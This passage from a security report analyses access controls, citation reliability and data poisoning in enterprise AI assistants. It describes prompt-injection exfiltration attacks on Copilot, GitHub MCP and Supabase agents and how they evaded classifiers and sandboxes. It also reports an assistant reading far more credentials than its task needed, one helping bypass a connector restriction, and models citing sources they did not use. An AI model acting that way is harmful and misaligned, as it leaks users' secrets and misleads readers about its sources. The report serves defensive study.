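Permissions also change. If Nadia leaves Harbour at noon and the index copies the access lists at midnight, she can search the project's files for another twelve hours. Budigi and Sirigiri measured a delay of only 3.54 milliseconds in their first design, but this was the time between two updates within one database and doesn't include the time needed to copy permissions from a company's file system. Checking the original access list before passing a passage to the model would avoid relying on an outdated copy, but would require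 an extra request. Retrieved passages can also remain in a conversation after the user loses access, so Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at each turn.

Some documents mix open and secret material. Fazlija and colleagues describe an HR file that contains both public job descriptions and performance reviews. A filter that judges whole documents must either hide the job descriptions or expose the reviews. Fazlija and colleagues therefore argue that models should learn to recognise sensitive information, as a supplement to ordinary access controls. The models they tested did this unreliably. A company could label each passage separately, but a person or a model would have to write the labels, and using a model would make the filter a hybrid control.

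Permitted facts can also reveal a forbidden one, even when each document passes the filter. Suppose Nadia may see that the average salary in a team of five is €60,000, and may open separate documents that show four of the salaries, which total €236,000. The fifth person must earn €64,000. Nadia could calculate this herself, but an assistant that searches every file makes such combinations easier to find.

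Graph retrieval can also expose restricted material, because it follows links from ordinary search results to related documents, people or projects. Nadia might be allowed to open the Harbour schedule but not the legal dispute linked to it, so the software has to check permissions at every link as well as on the first results. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which defences for such systems remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the permission labels were randomly wrong.

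### When someone else will read the answer

The filters described so far check the rights of the person who asks, which isn't enough when the assistant writes to someone else. Nadia is allowed to open her own private notes, so these filters wouldn't prevent the *leaking reply* to Alice.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an attack of this kind. The attacker can send email to the user but can't open any of the user's files. Hidden instructions lead the assistant to retrieve a confidential figure and disguise it in the reply. The user reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. The paper presents this as a worked scenario and doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

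Their remedy is to check the permissions of everyone involved before any document reaches the model. They state the rule for retrieval in words. In the earlier notation, if A(d) is the set of people who may open passage d and U is the set of people who will take part in the exchange, the search may return only

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and U ⊆ A(d) }

If U contains only Nadia, this is the ordinary filter. If U = {Nadia, Alice}, the search excludes Nadia's notes because Alice isn't in A(notes). The hidden text can still influence the reply, but it can't make the model reveal the price from notes it never received, even in disguised form.

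Bhatt and colleagues argue that a disguised message could also get past CaMeL's policies. A disguise wouldn't change CaMeL's tags, but it might deceive Nadia if she had to approve the reply.

The rule could make the assistant much less useful. Suppose Nadia may open 400 Harbour documents, her colleague Tom may open 300 of those, and Alice may open 12. The assistant can use 300 documents to write to Tom but only 12 to write to Alice. If Alice asks when the site will be ready, the project schedule probably isn't among the 12, although Nadia could properly tell her the date. Adding recipients can only reduce the number of available documents. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how many useful replies the rule would prevent.

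They allow an exception when the user reviews the draft and explicitly consents to the use of a document that some recipients can't open. When the assistant sends messages automatically, it must leave such documents out. Consent still depends on Nadia's judgement, but deciding whether to use the schedule in a reply to Alice is easier than finding a disguised number in a finished draft. If the system asked about each document separately, approving the schedule wouldn't expose her notes.

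The rule also requires the software to identify the recipients before it searches. In Nadia's first request, the assistant had to find out whose work was late and then message those people. It could search with her permissions to make the list, then run a separate search for each message using only documents that both she and the recipient may open. The model that writes the messages must not receive the results of the first search, because it could then reveal information from documents the recipient may not open.

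When the assistant edits a shared document, the software also has to check the permissions of everyone who can read it, including people who aren't working on it at the time. If Nadia asks the assistant to improve a report she is writing with Alice, anything it adds from Nadia's private files becomes visible to Alice.

### Documents absorbed through fine-tuning

A search filter can't remove information that a model learned during training. A company might fine-tune a model on its own files to teach it internal procedures and style. If those files include pay policies, the model may reveal them to an employee who isn't allowed to see them, even when the search returns nothing. Bhatt and colleagues point out that even a paraphrase can disclose a policy.

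They consider several other defences inadequate. Removing names from the training files doesn't hide a business plan, and an output filter can't determine which document an answer came from. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect a model, protects a single record better than it protects a subject that appears in hundreds of files. They argue that extending it to large groups of related files would make the model too poor to use.

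Their rule is that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may open every document used to train it. If E is the set of people who will use the model and T is the set of training documents, then

E ⊆ A(d) for every d in T

An administrator can choose the people in E first, and the software then selects every document that all of them may open. If the administrator has no group in mind, the software has to choose both the people and the documents. Bhatt and colleagues represent each person and each document as a point and draw a line between a person and a document if the person may open it. A valid choice is a biclique, a group of people and a group of documents with every possible line between them. Finding the largest biclique is computationally hard, so their method starts from the existing access lists. For each list, it collects all documents open to everyone on the list, adds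 anyone else who may open all of them, and multiplies the number of people by the number of documents. It then picks the combination with the largest product.

Suppose 200 employees may open 40 handbook documents, and the ten people on the Harbour project may also open 300 project files. A handbook model scores 200 × 40 = 8,000, while a Harbour model scores 10 × 340 = 3,400. The method would choose the handbook model, which everyone could use but would contain nothing about the project. The administrator can set a minimum number of documents, and with a minimum of 100, the method would choose the Harbour model.

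Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a company's data. The paper does not report how much the restriction reduces the models' usefulness. When a fine-tuned model also searches documents, everyone involved must have access to both the training files and the search results. There may be no suitable fine-tuned model for a reply to someone outside the company, so Bhatt and colleagues would use a general one.

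Changes in permissions are harder to handle in a model trained on the files than in a search. If Tom loses access to one Harbour file, the software can exclude it from his next search. To apply the same change to the Harbour model, the company would have to stop Tom from using the model or train a new version without that file.

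## Tests of source-cited answers

A model that learned a pay policy through fine-tuning can repeat it without retrieving a file, so the user has no source to check. A model that searches can name the documents behind its answer. In recent tests, leading models nearly always gave working links, but the linked pages often didn't support the claims in the answers. Citations can't block an action, so their value depends on how well they help a reader catch a false answer or an investigator trace one.

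### Three ways to attach a source

The simplest way to cite sources is for the software that runs the search to do it without the model. The software places the retrieved passages in the model's input, so it can list their documents under the answer. This list reliably shows what the model received. But if Nadia asks when Harbour's equipment will arrive and gets a list of five files, she still has to find the date herself, and the model may not have used any of them.

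More often, the model writes the citations, usually by putting a marker after each sentence, which software then turns into a link. The model generates these markers like any other text, so they can be wrong, and it may invent a web address. It is safer to let the model write only a document number and have the software look up the link. An invented number then leads nowhere, and planted instructions can't make the model send private data out of the company in a link's address.

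A company can also use a second program or model to add or check citations after the answer is written. Ordinary code can confirm that a quotation is exact, but a person or a model has to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes such a check for each claim in a medical answer.

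In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a cited source supports an answer from whether the citation reflects how the model arrived at that answer. A source added after the answer is generated may well support it, but can't reflect how the model arrived at it.

### Precision, recall and faithfulness

Let S be the statements in an answer that need a source, and let C(s) be the documents that the answer cites for statement s. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited documents support:

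recall = |{ s ∈ S : C(s) supports s }| / |S|

Citation precision is the share of individual citations in which the document supports the statement:

precision = |{ (s, d) : d ∈ C(s) and d supports s }| / |{ (s, d) : d ∈ C(s) }|

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make that statement. A model can fail the last condition by answering from what it learned in training and then citing a document that happens to fit, which they call post-rationalisation.

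Suppose Nadia's assistant gives her this answer:

| Sentence | Cited document | Does it support the sentence? | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equipment will arrive on 12 May. | April minutes | yes | yes |
| Goods from Switzerland need a customs declaration to enter the EU. | Supplier's email | yes | no, the model knew this from training |
| The site will be ready by then. | March schedule | no | no |
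| (same sentence) | Site plan | no | no |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations are correct, so precision is 50%. Only the citation to the minutes is faithful.

Nadia could find the problem with the last sentence by opening the schedule and the site plan. Reading the supplier's email wouldn't show her that the model never used it, because the email contains the same fact as the answer. A researcher would have to remove or change the email and see whether the answer changed.

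The citation to the email is harmless for Nadia, since the sentence is true and the email confirms it. But it could mislead an investigator if the company later learned that the email was forged and wanted to know which answers had relied on it.

### Testing whether models use what they cite

Wallat and colleagues reported that models post-rationalised up to 57% of their citations. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and a better control. A model first answers a question from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copy four words of its answer into a passage it didn't cite, and ask again. The original source is still there, so a model that cites what it used should keep the same citation.

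In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the edited passage for about 13% of statements (145 of 1,123). On a set based on other web pages, it moved for 2.9%.

The control is to run the same question without the copied words and subtract:

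effect of the edit = P(model cites passage | words added) − P(model cites passage | words not added)

The second term was zero in the main test, but it changed the conclusion in another version, where the researchers edited passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence and counted any citation of them. The model cited the edited passages in 79–90% of cases, but it cited them in 100% of cases without the edit, so the high rate does not show widespread post-rationalisation.

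Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third moved them slightly more often. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement from this training is unlikely.

These models had 7 billion parameters and couldn't run their own searches. The 57% result came from a much larger model and a different rule for choosing cases, so the two results aren't comparable. The 13% result also isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test shows that four words can redirect a citation, but the model may have used the right passage the first time.

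### How often the source supports the statement

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that their sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. If the unsupported statements had been distributed at random, a response with only three statements would have had a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of containing at least one, so the errors probably clustered in some responses.

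The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, as the EBU reports in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The security association ASIS reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they are pressing regulators to act, but their journalists are well qualified to judge whether an assistant has misreported a news story.

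Research agents search many pages and write long reports. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Code checked whether each cited link worked, and a model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
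|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Nearly all of these reports would convince a reader who only glances at the sources. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse than their predecessors. The three open-source models produced a cited report for only 17–40% of questions.

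The models' citations got worse when they searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, its sources supported 79% of its claims, but with 150 calls they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

The scoring may be too harsh. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the scoring program also applies it to the earlier uncited sentences, even if it belongs only to the last one. The model that judged relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence beyond that point.

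Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), in which citation accuracy was 78–94%, and a newer benchmark in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the agent with the most citations wasn't the most accurate. The benchmarks' definitions and tasks differ too much to establish a trend.

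### Why citations go wrong

In some research systems, one agent searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three such systems on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

The low scores had different causes, which recall alone wouldn't distinguish. In MS-Agent, most errors were problems with the citations themselves, so the statements could still be true. The final report sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of errors were statements that the agent's inputs didn't support, often precise statistics attached to sources that didn't contain them.

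Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of sentences, while AI-Q's researcher, which combined several documents, made them in 71%. So Nadia can probably trust a citation for a date in one contract more than one for a summary of the whole project. But none of these studies tested agents on a company's private files, where several versions of the same document may disagree.

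Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator original extracts instead of another agent's notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised recall, the share of statements needing support that had it, from about 65% to 70%, but with standard errors of three to four points, the gain could be chance. Precision, the share of citations that were sound, was already 88% before either repair. Checking only the citations would therefore give too favourable an impression of the report.

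The judge in this study was also a model. On a sample of 50 sentences, it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

### When the source is false

If the assistant takes the wrong contract deadline from a planted Harbour file and cites that file, Nadia gets the wrong date even though citation precision and recall are both 100% and the citation is faithful.

PoisonedRAG, which later studies treat as a standard example of knowledge poisoning, plants passages to change the answers to questions the attacker has chosen in advance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain that the passages have to do two jobs. The search must retrieve them, and the model must then adopt the false answer. The attack's chance of success is

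P(search retrieves the passage) × P(model adopts the claim | search retrieves it)

The size of the collection affects only the first factor, and may not affect it much. A planted file about Harbour's deadline competes only with other passages about that deadline, and a company with ten million documents may have just three of them.

PoisonedRAG uses several planted texts for each question, but more recent attacks need only one. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds a single document without querying the target system or knowing the model's parameters or which embedding model the search uses. The document contains no direct instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions would have little to find. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested another single-document attack and four earlier attacks on eight models and three sets of questions. No attack or defence was best in every test, so a company can't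 infer from one attack's failure that its system is safe.

Defences at the document store have received much less attention. Xu and colleagues classify 42 of the 64 attack papers in their survey as poisoning attacks, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers as work on the integrity and origin of stored documents. Experts chose the surveyed papers from a larger eligible set, so these proportions depend partly on their choices. Most defences try to recognise suspicious passages later, which is hard when the false text is fluent and fits the collection. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker with access to the system's internals caused a document detector to miss up to about 96% of planted documents.

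Some defences have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. With a simple majority vote, an attacker who replaces m of the retrieved passages can remove at most m correct votes and add at most m false ones, so the correct answer still wins if it originally led by more than 2m votes. If all five passages give the right deadline, Nadia's assistant still answers correctly after an attacker replaces two of them. If only the contract gives the deadline, however, one planted file can produce a tie. Voting therefore suits facts that many independent sources repeat, but a company's own facts often have only one source.

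Restricting who can add files to the Harbour folder would help more. Origin labels can also keep a planted file from authorising an action, but they don't correct the date in Nadia's answer.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

If Nadia later learns the real deadline, the company will want to find the false file before it misleads anyone else. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a method for this. A user reports a wrong answer with a feedback button, and the system searches the collection for the texts that caused it.

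RAGOrigin, the method in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), also starts from a question and its wrong answer. It narrows the collection to a few dozen candidate texts, scores each one's responsibility for that answer, and sets a threshold to separate planted texts from the rest. The threshold varies by case because attacks differ. Other methods in Liu and colleagues' survey locate the corrupted characters within a document or use the model's internal states to verify where an answer came from.

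A high detection rate isn't enough to make such a method safe to automate. Suppose one of 40 candidate files is planted, and the method catches 95% of planted files but wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It will usually flag the planted file, along with about two good ones (39 × 0.05). A person could easily review three files, but software that deleted every flagged file would lose about two good files for each planted one it removed.

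These methods also depend on someone noticing that an answer is wrong. Nadia may not notice until she has missed the deadline.

A log of what the search returned makes the work easier because it lists every passage the model received for Nadia's question, not only the one it cited. Once the company has found a false file, it can also use the log to list every other answer that might have relied on that file. Citations alone could miss some of those answers, because a model can use one passage and cite another.

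### What readers do with citations

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with American and Dutch doctors, participants said that checking an assistant's references gave them a sense of security. One Dutch doctor preferred Perplexity because it lists its sources. But interviews are weak evidence of how often doctors open those sources in a busy clinic, or whether they notice errors when they do.

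The chance that a citation exposes a false answer is

P(reader opens the source) × P(reader recognises the problem | reader opens it)

If Nadia opened one source in five and recognised half of the problems in those she opened, she would catch 10% of false answers. These figures are invented, but the share of problems she recognises should be especially low for a *poisoned answer*, because the source supports the answer.

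*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions for a reader to ask: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. For the false Harbour file, the answer to the first two is yes. To answer the third, Nadia would need to know who added the file and when, and whether it is a signed contract or someone's draft. Software can display this information beside the link without relying on a model, provided the records are correct. The article also points out that checking is extra work for a reader who already has a convenient answer.

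Onweller and colleagues found that links to relevant pages were common even when the pages didn't support the claims. They warn that this may give readers a false sense of trust. The concern is reasonable, but they didn't test it on readers.

### Citations as a security control

None of the citation studies described here compared attacks on the same agent with and without citations, so they don't measure how much harm citations prevent. That comparison would also need human readers, since a citation prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. The assessment below is based on how citations work and on the accuracy tests.

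| Threat | What a citation can do |
|---|---|
| *Unauthorised retrieval* | May reveal that the assistant used a forbidden document, after the user has read the answer |
| *Injected action* | Cannot block the action |
| *Injected exfiltration* | Cannot block the transfer |
| *Poisoned answer* | Can lead the reader to the false document, if she opens it and has reason to doubt it |
| *Agent error* | Can expose a false statement about a document, but cannot stop a message to the wrong person |
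| *Authorised misuse* | Cannot restrain a user who already knows what she is taking |

Users usually see an assistant's sources after it has acted, but a draft lets them check first. If the assistant shows Nadia a message with its sources before sending it, she can correct a false date or notice that the text draws on her private notes. The approval requirement holds the message back, and the citations only help her decide whether to send it.

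Citations are most useful to an investigator when the software records them separately from the model's text. An attacker who can plant instructions in a document may also be able to keep that document out of the citations, as in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. A log written by the search software would still include the document, because the model cannot edit the log.

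## Incidents and measurements in deployed systems

EchoLeak, an attack that could keep Copilot from citing the malicious email, got past several defences in a product that thousands of companies already used. Such cases can expose gaps between controls that a benchmark with simulated tools would miss. Of the six cases in the table, four are flaws that security researchers demonstrated an attacker could exploit, and none of their reports identifies a real victim. The other two are incidents at real companies that involved no attacker.

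| Case | What the agent could read and do | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Search an employee's mail, files and chats, and display answers | *injected exfiltration* |
| ReLeak, 2026 | The same, and also create documents and run code | *injected exfiltration* |
| GitHub connector, 2025 | Read public and private code, and publish changes | *injected exfiltration* |
| Supabase connector, 2025 | Read and change every table in a database | *injected exfiltration* |
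| Labelled emails in Copilot, 2026 | Search and summarise an employee's mail | closest to *agent error* |
| Passwords in a settings file, 2026 | Read files on a programmer's computer | *agent error* |

AI developers also disclosed in 2026 that agents in their own security tests had reached external systems, but those agents were doing very different work from that of an office assistant.

### EchoLeak: permissions that held while data leaked

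Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files, internal sites and chats that the employee has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider with no access to Copilot could steal data through it by sending an employee one email.

Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker needed no account and could email the employee from any address. The researchers wrote the email to match questions on many topics. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot a question and its search returned the email, even if the employee had never opened it. The planted text then led the model to put sensitive information into the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser requested the image, which sent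 the information to the attacker.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Its tools therefore looked safe, but displaying an answer was also a way to send data out. They and Ravia describe these controls:

| Control | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | A model screened incoming text | Missed the email |
| Link removal | Software deleted outside links from answers | Missed some ways of writing a link |
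| List of approved sites | The browser loaded images only from these sites | Included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses |
| Source citations | The answer named the documents behind it | Left out the email |
| Per-user permissions | The search returned only what the employee could open | Held |

The permission check worked, because the employee was entitled to everything Copilot retrieved. But it didn't cover the attacker, who received the data without being a user. Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that checks everyone involved in an exchange, but it would have helped only if the software had counted the sender of each retrieved email as a participant.

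The permissions limited the damage. An attacker could steal only what was in the model's input, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had retrieved for that employee. If Copilot had searched with a company-wide account, an email to any employee could have exposed the whole company's files.

Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes certain links and images from incoming mail, and reportedly lets companies exclude outside messages from Copilot in some contexts. Excluding those messages gives broader protection because it removes untrusted content, one part of the lethal trifecta, but Copilot then can't answer questions about them.

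Ravia instead recommends a real-time guardrail that his company developed, but he gives no test results for it. His own account is a reason for caution, since he found Microsoft's classifier easy to bypass and says the planted text could pass for ordinary directions to an employee.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, based on what an attacker could have done. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a victim. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, though he doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. A lack of customer reports would be weak evidence that no attack occurred, because an employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

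### More ways out of Copilot

In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three further attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as zero-click attacks, like EchoLeak. The attacker again needed only to email an employee, and Microsoft's classifier again failed to stop the planted text. The data left by new routes:

- Copilot put it in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched that address;
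- Copilot put it in a link inside a new document, and Microsoft's background software opened the link;
- Copilot ran code that sent it from a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the code should have had no way to reach the internet.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each route worked on its own. The researchers had used AI agents to generate and test the malicious text, a method that also makes such searches easier for attackers. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the document could leak data after the conversation had ended, and that Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic.

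The bound on harm, H(P), holds only if every route out passes through the enforcing software. Copilot's images, documents and code each had their own connections to the network. Fixing the route that EchoLeak used left these others open, so Copilot could still take actions that Microsoft did not intend to allow. Per-user permissions again held, limiting the theft to what one employee could open.

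The team reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft repaired them between 17 September and 15 November. The last flaw to be repaired stayed open for at least 87 days after the team reported it. Cato knows of no affected customers. By early December, only the sandbox flaw had a full public record, so outsiders depend mainly on Cato for details of the other two.

A second company, Rubrik, had broken out of Copilot's code sandbox earlier in the year. When the victim uploaded a document containing hidden instructions, the attacker gained a two-way connection for questioning the victim's Copilot. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. According to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the sandbox had no internet connection, but its host machine did. A flaw in the software that ran the sandbox let the attacker's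 code reach the host. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026, two months after Rubrik reported it, and paid a $48,000 reward.

Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes another attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which required one click and could expose emails, meeting details and login codes. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that planted instructions could also make Salesforce's agents leak customer records through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. An outsider who runs the lookup service for an address can read any data in that address, even if the agent never opens a web page.

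### GitHub: public and private code in one session

Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated a data theft that used GitHub's official connector and needed no hidden network route. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers set up a public repository, planted an issue in it, as anyone could, and asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened private repositories and published what it found, including the names of private projects, the account owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

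GitHub's permissions still prevented outsiders from opening a private repository directly, but the agent held an access token for both public and private repositories. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, and the model's safety training didn't stop the attack. Invariant Labs writes that many injection detectors also miss the attack, but gives no figures for this or for how often the attack works.

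By default, the agent's software, Claude Desktop, asks the user to approve each tool call. These requests could have stopped the theft, but Invariant Labs warns that many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also reports this claim, as the researchers' suspicion rather than a measurement.

Invariant Labs proposes that software limit each session to one repository. If r₁ is the first repository that the agent opens, the software blocks every later call to a repository r unless

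r = r₁

An agent that starts by reading public issues then can't open private code, no matter how the attacker words the planted text. Invariant Labs writes that this restriction preserves full functionality within the permitted boundaries, but some ordinary tasks cross those boundaries, such as updating a program in one repository and the library it depends on in another. Because the company sells software that enforces such rules, its claims about how convenient they are need independent testing.

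The company believes the problem can't be fixed in GitHub's connector alone, because each tool works as intended and the danger comes from combining them. GitHub (2025) later announced a partial fix that blocks connector calls that would expose passwords or similar secrets in public repositories, although most users can override the block. A salary or a private project's name isn't a secret of this kind, so the change probably wouldn't have stopped the demonstration.

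The same combination reappeared in a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which was then in preview. MCP.Directory's *GitLost* describes how researchers at Noma Security used a public issue to make the product leak the contents of private repositories. Noma disclosed the attack in July 2026, more than a year after the first demonstration.

### Supabase: an agent exempt from the database's rules

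Supabase provides databases to software developers, many of whom use row-level security to decide which records each user may see. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a connected agent could expose records that those rules were meant to protect. In the demonstration, a customer plants instructions in a support ticket, and a developer later asks the coding agent Cursor to list recent tickets. The agent reads the instructions, copies private records from another table and writes them into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

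Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the permissions of everyone involved:

| Who | What the database allows |
|---|---|
| Customer | Create their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | Read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Run any command on any table |

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's explanation that the agent's credential bypasses all row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes this, saying the rules "remain fully enforced", but concedes that the connector ran with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible, because the database applied its rules to the customer and the support worker but exempted the agent's credential.

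If the agent had used the support worker's credential, it could still have obeyed the planted text, but it couldn't have opened the private records.

Supabase had also tried guardrails. It wrapped database results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with classifiers. It reports that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", but gives no rates. Supabase is admitting a limit of its own work, so its report deserves more weight than most companies' statements about their safeguards.

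Supabase offers settings that make the agent read-only or limit it to one project or selected groups of tools. A read-only agent couldn't have copied the records into the ticket. Supabase still considers injection the main risk for such an agent, which could send what it reads through another connected tool. The company advises developers never to connect agents to live customer data, and recommends CaMeL to those who control the whole system. It also planned to let the connector use a developer's existing row-level rules, which would address the excessive privilege directly. The company knew of no customer who had lost data through such an attack.

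General Analysis assumed that developers would give an agent a powerful credential and connect it to live data. Supabase's author initially wanted to dispute this assumption, but accepted that people who build software alone with AI tools often work on their live databases. The demonstration is therefore more realistic for these developers than for a large company with a separate security team, though Supabase doesn't report how many developers work this way.

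### Copilot and emails labelled confidential

A company can label an email as confidential and set a rule to keep Copilot from processing anything with that label. Such a rule is an architectural control. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some labelled emails despite these rules.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. No attacker or model error was involved; the model summarised text that the software should have withheld.

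Per-user permissions held, because users are allowed to read their own sent and draft messages. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they weren't authorised to see, but objects that this overlooks why companies use confidentiality labels. For example, an employee may open her own confidential email about a dismissal, but her company may not want Copilot to summarise it, because she could paste the summary into another document. The bug removed that protection, though it exposed much less than a search that returned other people's mail would have.

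The bug was first detected on 21 January, according to *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026). Office365ITPros describes that as the day customers first reported the problem, so the bug may have existed for some time before. Microsoft issued its notice on 3 February, was distributing a repair by 10 February, and estimated that the repair would be complete on 24 February.

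When Office365ITPros tested the repaired rule, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. This reply protected the text but confirmed that a labelled message existed, which is harmless when the message is the user's own.

A coding error like this one tends to affect everything that meets the same condition, whereas a guardrail classifier may catch one email and miss a reworded version of it. Such an error can therefore expose many customers at once, but testers can reproduce it and programmers can fix it. Office365ITPros observes that checking the Sent Items folder should have been an easy test.

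### Passwords that an assistant didn't need

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that NordLayer, a company that sells software for monitoring AI use, found a coding assistant with far more access than its task required. An engineer had asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a settings file for the one access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for an HR system and credentials for a business-data service.

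The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI provider. When it later encountered a copy of the project without the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. This exposed more credentials, and only afterwards did the assistant acknowledge the mistake and recommend replacing them.

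The assistant was allowed to read the file, so no permission check failed. A separate credential store that released only the GitLab token would have prevented the first leak, provided the assistant couldn't also open the original file. A more careful model might have read only the line it needed, but it would have had to do so in every session.

In another case that NordLayer observed, a company's connector seemed to prevent an assistant from reading pages in Confluence, an internal documentation system. An employee asked whether an API token, a credential that lets programs use a service directly, would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted the connector but not token access to the same pages. The employee may have wanted only to save time, and may have been allowed to read the pages in a browser, so it isn't clear that anyone obtained forbidden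 information.

### Which cases become public

Nearly all these reports come from people who look for such failures, several of whom also sell protection against them. Copilot is an attractive subject because it had about 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office365ITPros, and because Microsoft pays rewards for reported vulnerabilities. A small company's own assistant may be much less secure but attract no researchers.

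A successful attack on a real company becomes public only if someone notices it and then discloses it. If E is the number of exposed systems, the expected number of public cases is

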